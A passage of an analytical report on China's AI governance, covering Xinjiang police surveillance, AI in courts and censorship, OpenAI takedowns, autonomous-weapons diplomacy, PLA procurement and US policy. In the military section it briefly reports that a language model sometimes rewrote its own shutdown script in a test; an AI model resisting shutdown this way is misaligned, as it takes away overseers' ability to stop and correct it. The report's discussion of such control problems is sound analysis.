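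1. Cameras recognise faces and number plates. In Xinjiang, checkpoints also scan identity cards, and "wifi sniffers" record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers.
2. Software merges these records with police files and other data, using each person's national identity number.
3. The system looks for matches with wanted people, or for behaviour that its rules treat as abnormal, and alerts the police.
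4. Officers stop, visit or question the person and enter what they learn, which adds to the file.

A Chinese book from 2018 shows what a merged database looks like to a police officer. *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, by netaskari, describes the book's screenshots of an application for the police in Hunan province. The application's overview page shows how many "ex-convicts", "drug addicts" and "ethnic minorities" live in an area, so a resident with no criminal record can appear in a police category because of ethnicity alone.

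City services and policing often use the same equipment. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes the "City Brain" of Shanghai's Pudong district. It tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls and waste disposal violations, and by 2021 it reportedly drew on at least 290,000 cameras. In one township the government hired Baidu to build a platform that would spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, though the tender did not specify which crowds.

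In 2020 a police newspaper reported that a similar system in Hangzhou had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Most people would welcome that result, but the same methods can find a peaceful protester. After the protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, the authorities visited people at home and warned them, including some who had covered their faces and never spoken to the police.

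### The Xinjiang police app

The most detailed technical evidence is in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 report by Human Rights Watch. The group obtained a phone app that connects officers to Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that collects data on residents and picks out people for investigation. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app so the researchers could read its source code and recreate many of its screens. A person familiar with the app recognised the screenshots. The researchers had no password, so they never saw the central system or a real person's file.

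The app prompts officers to record details such as height, blood type, and religious and political status. It lists 36 types of people for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. People can also attract suspicion by using more electricity than normal, avoiding their front door or rarely socialising with neighbours.

Suppose a woman drives a car registered to her brother. A camera reads the plate, and a checkpoint identifies her. Because she isn't the registered owner, the system sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions her, records whether she uses any of the 51 tools, and notes whether she needs further investigation. The authorities have sent some of the people the system flagged to political education camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people at the time.

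Much of the system seemed to run on simple if-then rules like this one, and Human Rights Watch doubted that it was as sophisticated as the authorities claimed. The system used AI mainly to recognise faces and vehicles. The worst harm came from the rules officials chose and from their power to detain people without trial, so more accurate AI would not have prevented it.

Human control did not prevent it either. Early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, but according to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow it without question. People controlled the system as a whole, but the officers who used it had little freedom to correct its mistakes.

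OHCHR reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in various facilities there since 2016. It also studied Chinese laws, official statistics and leaked police files, and never relied on a leaked document alone. It found signs of a consistent pattern in which software could flag people for downloading Islamic religious material or contacting someone abroad. A flag could lead to detention. OHCHR cites Human Rights Watch's analysis of the app, so the two sources are not fully independent, but OHCHR's interviews are separate evidence.

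The Chinese government replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" and interferes in its internal affairs, according to WorldECR (2022), a journal on export controls. The government says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incidents since 2016 and credits its own approach. The threat was real, as attackers had bombed a market in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2014. But an absence of attacks does not show that the state needed to monitor everyone's electricity use, and Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the system looked for had no clear link to terrorism.

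The app's code dates from November 2017, so it cannot show how Xinjiang's police work in 2026. The legal basis seems to have changed less. WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024) reports that after talks with the authorities and a visit to the region, the UN office understood that "many problematic laws and policies" remained in place.

### Do protests lead police to buy AI?

Xinjiang is an extreme case. For the rest of the country, the best statistical evidence comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. They then tested whether unrest in one quarter of the year led local police and other security agencies to buy more face recognition AI in the next. In simplified form, their model is:

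AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + effects of place, time and local conditions + error

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases per head rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (β ≈ 0.2).

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers looked only at unrest they could predict from the local weather combined with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China. Weather should not by itself make the police want face recognition. The estimated effect was larger with this method, between about 0.35 and 0.38.

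The purchases also seemed to help curb unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

Beraja and colleagues inferred political motives from timing, since contracts rarely state them. Their data on unrest come from news reports in a country with censorship, and include demands for material aid and threats of boycotts as well as protests. They caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if police buy face recognition only to catch ordinary criminals.

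An official who sees social stability as a public good would probably call these purchases people-centred. Workers who want to protest about unpaid wages might disagree, because the cameras make it riskier to complain. The purchases also help the AI industry grow. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers.

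### Language models in policing and the courts

Language models can help police with work that older systems did badly, such as combining reports from several agencies. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had started using DeepSeek's models. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help deploy officers.

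Local authorities in China are adding computer vision and language models to millions of old cameras so that police can analyse behaviour automatically and try to predict unrest, according to a 2026 Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. The reporters reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents and spoke to people in the industry. The campaign followed a directive that the government issued in 2024 after violent attacks. The procurement documents only record what officials want to buy, so they can't establish whether the software can predict unrest.

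Surveillance is only part of what local governments want from AI. CSET translated a list from the city of Xiamen of more than 100 possible uses for AI. Most were harmless, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers mark assignments, though several districts wanted AI for surveillance.

The courts are a clearer example of what human control can mean in practice. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop AI systems by 2025, but said that AI would assist and never make rulings. Shanghai had already introduced its "206 System", which the company iFlyTek built to connect police, prosecutors and courts. It helps officials assess how dangerous a suspect is and decide whether to arrest them. Two academics with access to the system found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

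Shanghai's prosecutors also use a language model that recommends charges and sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison must explain why and complete an approval form. This could catch careless or corrupt decisions, but it makes agreeing with the model the easier choice, even though a person formally decides. Defendants are in a worse position. The academics found that prosecutors gave the defence only the 206 System's final recommendation, without its data, methods or accuracy. Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024, so a defendant has little chance of correcting a bad recommendation at trial.

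AI now does much of the censoring online. Ryan and colleagues studied company documents and more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. They found that software removes banned posts within seconds, while people still judge satire and coded language. The state is also funding language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean because commercial models handle them poorly. One stated purpose is to monitor what speakers of these languages write and say.

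ASPI advises on Australian security policy, and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study. The researchers chose their subjects partly because the risks to human rights were growing in those areas, so the subjects are not a balanced sample of Chinese AI. But much of the evidence comes from tenders and announcements by Chinese officials, who had no reason to make their systems look repressive.

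### Requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI has seen a little of this work because some of the people doing it used ChatGPT. The company blocks accounts that break its rules and publishes reports about them.

| Report | What the accounts did |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Debugged code and wrote sales material for a tool that supposedly sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West |
| October 2025 | Asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media |
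| February 2026 | Edited status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics |
| June 2026 | Asked for help designing systems to monitor social media, among other work |

Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes the first case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the second, in which the accounts seemed linked to Chinese government bodies, but the company thought that individuals were acting on their own initiative. The accounts in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) probably came from China and mainly produced comments and cartoons about American policy.

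The February 2026 case is the most serious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. The status reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. The tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials to frighten critics. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested the operators went ahead without it.

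The writer of a status report has reason to exaggerate. OpenAI may also be biased, because it competes with Chinese developers and tells the American government that it builds "democratic AI". But its investigators found online activity that matched some of the tactics and targeted critics around the world as well as people in China. China cannot defend operations against people in other countries as an internal affair, and such operations are hard to reconcile with its calls for respect for sovereignty.

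### Which protections bind the police?

China does protect people's data from companies. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats face data as sensitive and lets people refuse important decisions that a machine makes alone. Under face recognition rules that followed in June 2025, a business must offer another way to prove identity if one would serve the same purpose, and nobody may install face recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Companies need a parent's consent to process the data of children under 14. The 2026 ban on virtual partners for minors shows that Chinese regulators will restrict a profitable product to protect individuals.

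These protections have practical effects. In 2020, even before the data law, a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the face data of a visitor who had sued it.

The data law also applies to state bodies, including the police, and they may collect only the data their legal duties require. But its exceptions remove most of the provisions a person could use against these bodies.

| | Companies | Police |
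|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually necessary, and separately for face data | Not necessary for legal duties |
| Notice | Must tell people what they collect and why | May stay silent if notice would hinder their duties |
| Cameras in public places | Only for public security, with clear signs | The same, but public security is their job |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover | A higher state body orders a correction |

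The Ministry of Public Security issued the face recognition rules with the CAC, so the police helped write the limits on the technology they use. Human Rights Watch notes that the ministry answers only to the Party and does not have to report its surveillance to any other agency. According to OHCHR, counter-terrorism law gives the police further powers to collect biometric data, with little independent oversight.

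A customer can therefore refuse a face scan at a gym and complain to a regulator, but a driver flagged by the police platform has no comparable remedy. Under the test set out earlier, AI is people-centred if people can challenge harmful uses of it, including uses by the state. China meets much of that test when companies use AI but largely fails it when the police do.

### Do Chinese people object?

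If surveillance serves the people, their opinion of it should matter. Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States for *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), and found that acceptance of face recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. Many Chinese respondents may sincerely value the safety and convenience, and it would be condescending to assume they all answered out of fear.

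Such surveys are still weak evidence of consent. Respondents may worry about who will read their answers, and online samples can miss the people the police watch most closely. A national survey could show strong support even if nearly every Uyghur objected.

Censorship also affects what respondents know. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao, 2022) describes an experiment on Chinese students' support for social credit, a set of schemes that reward and punish behaviour. Support fell when the researchers told students that the state could use the schemes for repression. Some of the public's approval may therefore depend on people not knowing how the state uses their data.

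### Hypocrisy or a different idea of safety?

Chinese officials advertise much of their surveillance, which suggests they are not being hypocritical. Police newspapers celebrate arrests that cameras made possible, and cities publish tenders for crowd alarms. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to apply AI deeply in public security. The State Council's 2025 AI Plus plan promotes AI in "social governance", which Ryan and colleagues take to include predictive policing. For most of the country, then, the record fits a consistent policy. Officials use "people-centred" to mean that AI should keep society safe and orderly, and they build systems for that purpose.

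Ryan and colleagues go further and argue that AI safety in China serves the state rather than the individual. This is too simple, because the rules on companies, face scans and children do protect individuals, though rarely from the state.

The argument that China's policy is different but consistent is weakest in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch judged that many, perhaps all, of the surveillance practices there appeared to break Chinese law. The authorities said they targeted terrorists "with precision", but their software collected data on everyone. OHCHR sought access from 2018, but its High Commissioner could not visit until 2022, partly because of the pandemic. The government would have had less reason to delay outside scrutiny if it had been confident that its policy served the people.

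Even a standard of collective welfare has to count everyone's welfare. Xinjiang had 11.6 million Uyghurs in 2020, and officials can call mass surveillance and detention there people-centred only if they give very little weight to Uyghurs' suffering. In Shanghai, Xi said that AI should not erode the "cultures of different countries". That principle protects China's culture from foreign technology, but it does not protect a minority inside China whose language the state is training AI to monitor.

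Chinese leaders may still sincerely fear losing control of AI, since a government that wants to control its people has good reason to fear AI it cannot control. But Benjamin Hilton, a writer on AI safety, counts AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information and public opinion among the technology's catastrophic risks, as the China Media Project points out. By that definition, the Chinese state is adding to a danger that its own safety frameworks do not cover.

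## Does China's position on autonomous weapons match what its military builds?

China's formal position on autonomous weapons matches what its military is publicly known to build, mainly because the position would ban almost nothing that an army would want. China's broader statements fit its conduct less well. Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council in 2023 that machines must not kill autonomously. But under China's detailed papers for arms control negotiators, a weapon that picks its own targets can be acceptable if it stays under human control, can be stopped and complies with the laws of war.

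### A forum that works by consensus

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. China has joined the convention and all five protocols. The members began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 and created an expert group in 2016. The group's mandate for 2018 required it to work and adopt its report by consensus.

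A single objection can therefore stop a decision, so a government that doesn't want a treaty can speak in favour of one and let others block it. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel all rejected new law on these weapons, so China could call for a ban with little risk that one would be adopted.

In a paper for the convention's November 2025 meeting, China (2025) called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and stressed consensus. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, disagrees. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), it argues for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

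### From a ban on use to five characteristics

China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons as early as December 2016. On 13 April 2018, its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then added China to its list of 26 states in favour of a ban (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). When the campaign asked for details, the delegation said China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production.

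Under such a ban, a country could design, build and stockpile the weapons, and its rivals would have to trust it not to use them. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent, since it bans their use and transfer but not their development. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans development and production too.

China next set out general principles in *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The paper states that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure people can suspend them at any time. In it, China asks countries to show "self-restraint" in research and not to seek "absolute military advantage". China also opposes "overstretching the notion of national security", a complaint Xi repeated in Shanghai almost five years later. Like most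 of China's appeals on AI, these are addressed to all countries, and China did not name a weapon it would give up.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is more precise. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics, which China had first listed in 2018:

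1. lethality, meaning a large enough explosive charge or other means to kill;
2. autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
3. impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
4. indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
5. evolution, meaning that the weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

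China proposed banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, notes that some of the other governments that proposed a similar split do not require the full set. Some of those governments would ban any lethal weapon that operates completely outside human control, whether or not it learns or kills at random.

### A drone that escapes the definition

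Suppose an army launches a drone with a warhead to search a valley for tanks. The drone finds and identifies a tank, then attacks it without human approval. An operator can call the drone back until impact.

| Characteristic | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguably, because nobody approves the attack, but an operator could intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No, because the operator can recall it |
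| Indiscriminate killing | No, if it reliably attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | No, because it doesn't learn in use |

The drone has at most two of the characteristics, so China's ban would not cover it. It would probably count as acceptable, since China allows "a high degree of autonomy" in a weapon that complies with the laws of war, as long as people control it and can suspend it at any time. Yet most people would think of this kind of weapon when they heard that machines must not kill autonomously.

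Removing the recall function would not bring the drone under the ban either, because it would still discriminate between targets and would not evolve. But the drone would no longer meet China's conditions for an acceptable weapon. A weapon that discriminates between targets but cannot be stopped therefore fits neither of China's two categories.

If the enemy jams a drone's radio link during a battle, the operator can no longer recall it, even if the recall function works perfectly in tests. China's paper does not specify whether human control has to survive jamming.

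A weapon with all five characteristics would be nearly useless to a commander, who could not direct it, stop it or keep it away from friendly troops, so China would give up very little by banning it. The paper describes the list as not exhaustive, but each new characteristic would make the ban narrower if a weapon had to have them all.

A narrow definition is defensible. China argues that autonomy in one part of an attack need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire faster than its crew can decide. Negotiators might also find it easier to ban the worst weapons first and widen the ban later. But China left countries to "decide on their own specific measures" for weapons outside the definition, and it has published no known rule on when a person must approve an attack by its own forces.

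China has since accepted a wider text. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, the group reached consensus on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the text leaves open whether any future rules would be binding.

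### What China voted for and signed

China has also had to take a position outside the expert group. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, which produce non-binding declarations. The table lists votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

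| Date | Measure | Outcome | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI summit in The Hague, call to action | About 60 states endorsed it | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Military AI summit in Seoul, blueprint for action | About 60 states endorsed it | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Both leaders agreed | Agreed |
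| December 2024 | Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Did not vote against |
| December 2025 | Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Did not vote against |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit in A Coruña, declaration | 35 of 85 states endorsed it | Did not endorse |
| November 2026 | Review conference of the weapons convention | Consensus on further talks | Did not block |

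CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports the 2023 vote. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain Inform* reports the 2024 vote, and its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports both 2025 votes. China's refusal in 2026 was not unusual, since the United States also declined, according to the title of Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

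China's abstention in December 2025 is the hardest of these to reconcile with its position. Its preference for the convention could explain its earlier caution, since a separate process in the Assembly might compete with the expert group. That explanation fits the 2025 vote less well, because the resolution asked the convention's own members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticises the resolution as modest and deferential to the expert group. In 2018 China had asked for negotiations on a ban, but in 2025 it abstained on a text that pointed towards negotiations. It may have objected to particular wording, and an abstention is milder than the votes against by Russia and the United States.

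The review conference in November 2026 was the best chance so far to start negotiations. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They did commit to developing rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's article of the same title (2026) blames the weak result on large arms producers "like the US and Russia". China was not named as an obstacle, but the forum works by consensus, so other states could block a mandate without China's help.

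### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific limit on military AI that Xi is publicly known to have accepted. The two leaders also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase that appears in China's 2021 position paper.

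The statement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections. It covers the decision to launch, so AI could still be used in the systems that detect an attack or advise leaders how to respond. A leader with full control of the final decision could still rely on a false warning from one of these systems. China probably gave up little by agreeing to the statement, because the Party insists on commanding the armed forces and so already had strong reasons not to let software launch a nuclear missile.

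In a December 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, only China did not vote against it. This is modest evidence that China is sincere about nuclear weapons, since it could have voted with the other four without diplomatic repercussions.

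### What the military says it wants

Strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed wing of the Communist Party, expect "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争), in which each side uses AI to try to find targets, make decisions and attack faster than the other. They see it as the next stage after mechanised warfare, which depended on tanks and aircraft, and "informationised" warfare, which depends on sensors and networks. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". At the Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

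The military's definition is broader than the diplomats'. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) compares the five characteristics with a 2011 PLA dictionary, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The drone in the example easily fits that definition. The comparison is limited because a dictionary describes a whole class of weapons, while a treaty has to specify which ones to ban. Still, it shows that Chinese officers had a word for weapons of this kind years before Chinese diplomats used a definition that left them out of the proposed ban.

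Kania also notes that on the day in April 2018 when China's delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible, since China wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons. Their timing may also reflect a lack of coordination between the foreign ministry and the military, which would fit the explanation that China's agencies have different aims.

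### What the military buys

Procurement records are better evidence than doctrine because they show what the military spends money on. CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI contracts that PLA units and state defence companies published in 2020. The largest group was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, and others were for intelligence analysis, maintenance, training, electronic warfare and target recognition. In 2025 CSET published a larger study of 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Big state-owned companies won many of the contracts, but so did private firms and civilian universities.

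Both samples leave out secret contracts, and contracts for autonomous weapons are probably the most likely to be secret. The studies show that the PLA is buying AI for most of its work, including work that doesn't involve killing, but they can't establish how many of its weapons choose their own targets.

Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China among the states that have invested heavily in AI to develop autonomous weapons for air, land and sea. The organisation campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, but its description fits the contracts and what China has shown in public. The table separates weapons in service from those that China has only displayed or tested.

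| System | Status | Who chooses the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones such as the GJ-2 | In service | A remote operator |
| Harpy drones, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s | Acquired for service | The drone, after launch, but it attacks radars |
| Robot dogs with rifles | Shown in exercises, including one with Cambodia in 2024 | A remote operator |
| Large uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles | Shown at the Beijing parade of September 2025 | Not publicly known |
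| Drone swarms | Contests, tests and demonstrations | Not publicly known |
| Planning systems that use language models | Mostly research papers and tenders | Officers, with advice from the system |

The Harpy is the clearest case of a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. It can kill the radar's crew, but its target is equipment. In its 2022 paper, China asks negotiators to distinguish between weapons aimed at equipment and weapons aimed at people. That distinction would help protect systems like the Harpy from a ban.

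Chinese officials said they had chosen the equipment for the 2025 parade from systems already in service. A parade can't confirm that or show how a weapon behaves without an operator. A vehicle that drives itself may still need a person to fire its gun. As far as is publicly known, China has not fielded a weapon that selects and attacks people without further human action. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had, because the difference between such a weapon and one that needs an operator may lie in the software, which an army could change quickly.

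Human control is hardest to maintain over drone swarms. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. If each of 200 drones found a target and the soldier needed five seconds to check each one, approving every attack would take almost 17 minutes, by which time many of the targets would have moved. The soldier could instead approve the whole attack at once, or let the drones attack and step in if something looked wrong. China's papers don't clearly rule out either option. They require human control, the ability to suspend the weapon at any time and compliance with the laws of war, but they don't say that a person must approve each attack.

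### Language models in the military

The PLA is also using commercial AI. In November 2024 Reuters reported that PLA-linked researchers had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. A year later Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had advertised a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model to carry out support missions autonomously. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records existed.

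Most of these uses concern planning and analysis. A language model that summarises intelligence doesn't fire a weapon, but an officer who trusts a bad summary may attack the wrong building. The models also raise a problem for China's promise that people will always be able to suspend military AI. In Concordia AI's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script. Designers could give a military system a separate switch that the model cannot reach, but no public Chinese rule is known to require one.

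### Officers who fear losing control

The PLA's habits are some of the best evidence that China takes human control seriously. Kania argues that Chinese commanders prize centralised control and hesitate to give junior officers much freedom, let alone machines. The PLA must also protect the Party's rule, so a weapon that behaves unpredictably is a political danger as well as a military one. Kania describes a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

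Chinese military writers have raised similar concerns. A 2024 CSET study of dozens of Chinese journal articles found that defence experts doubted the quality of the PLA's data and networks and questioned whether its officers could trust AI. Some feared that AI would speed up a crisis or lead commanders to misjudge the enemy. In July 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, warned that humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and by accident, and called for research on the ethics and law of using them.

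Others sound more eager. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the arms maker Norinco, predicted in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, according to a CNAS report by Gregory Allen. Norinco has an interest in making that prediction, though officers who run the present system also have an interest in doubting it.

These worries make it unlikely that the PLA wants a weapon that nobody can stop, but they don't imply that it would reject a reliable weapon that kills without human approval. A person "in" the loop has to approve each attack, while a person "on" the loop supervises the weapon. Kania found less resistance among Chinese officers to the second arrangement than one might expect from their concern with control. China's fear of losing control therefore looks sincere, and its proposed ban covers little beyond the weapons it already fears.

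### Would anyone accept limits alone?

China's defenders can reply that no major power accepts limits on its weapons that its rivals reject. The American and Russian votes support this argument, and so does the military value of autonomous weapons. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would try to jam each other's drones, so a drone that could finish its attack without a radio link would have a large advantage. If China alone gave up such weapons, its forces would be weaker and its rivals would have no reason to follow.

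This explains why China keeps building, but not why its proposal is so narrow. China could have offered to give up every weapon that attacks people without human approval, on condition that the United States and Russia did the same. As long as they refused, China would have given up nothing, and the offer would have embarrassed them. Instead, China proposed banning only weapons that meet all five of its conditions, which suggests that it would want some weapons that attack people without human approval even if everyone else agreed to give them up.

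The difficulty of verification may be another reason for China's caution. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to prove that a drone always waits for human approval, so a government might refuse a broad ban because it expected others to cheat. But Kania cites the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China joined some arms control treaties after Mao that constrained its own forces.

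Kania also suggests that China may support a ban to put pressure on democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion. If so, China could support a ban without expecting a treaty, because arguing for one would be enough to slow its rivals. This is hard to test while the United States and Russia do the most to block a treaty. The rules due by 2028 may offer a better test if the other powers ever accept a text that covers recallable drones, because China would then have to decide whether to object.

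## Is the gap between words and practice wider in China than in the United States?

The gap is wider in China for frontier AI, mostly because the American government now promises little. Xi Jinping asks the world to keep AI under human control, but no Chinese regulator is publicly known to have stopped a model because of its dangerous abilities. In June 2026 the Trump administration made an American company withdraw two models, even though Trump opposes strict regulation. The difference between the two countries is smaller for surveillance and weapons.

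A government that promised nothing would have no gap between words and practice, even if its safety record were poor. The comparison therefore also has to cover what each country does about catastrophic risk.

### From Biden's warnings to Trump's race

Like Xi's, President Joe Biden's words went further than his rules. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. These requirements were binding, but the order gave no agency the power to block a dangerous model.

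Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, the body that later tested Kimi K3.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is less dismissive than those speeches. Most of it is about removing rules, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. But in it the White House also told CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, called for research on interpretability and control, and proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. China's global action plan, published three days later, does not mention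 biological weapons.

The American plan has political content too. Under the plan, federal agencies would buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", and CAISI would check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. An American developer can ignore the bias requirement unless it sells to the government, but a public AI service in China cannot launch without passing political tests.

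Trump's remarks have been inconsistent. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes a May 2026 Fox News interview in which he said it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", then said he wanted some. In Shenzhen on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that he named no rule he wanted to withdraw.

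Trump still supported some controls. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that days before his warning, the Commerce Department had issued a licensing rule for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using computing power there. Trump thus adds rules that slow Chinese developers while rejecting any that would slow American ones, which is close to what Xi means by overstretching national security.

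### The withdrawal of two models

By the time Trump spoke in Shenzhen, his administration had also interfered with American developers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

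The withdrawal is the most costly known act by either government against one of its own country's frontier models, since it took a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days. Two other possible motives weaken it as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Export controls determine which foreigners may have a technology, so the motive may have been to prevent leakage, as it probably was for much of China's draft export list. The US government had also been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, so a political motive is hard to rule out.

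The administration then returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Chinese companies also promised safety teams in their 2024 pledge, but they did not promise outside checks. The American accord counts as a statement rather than conduct until the auditors start work.

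### What the states require

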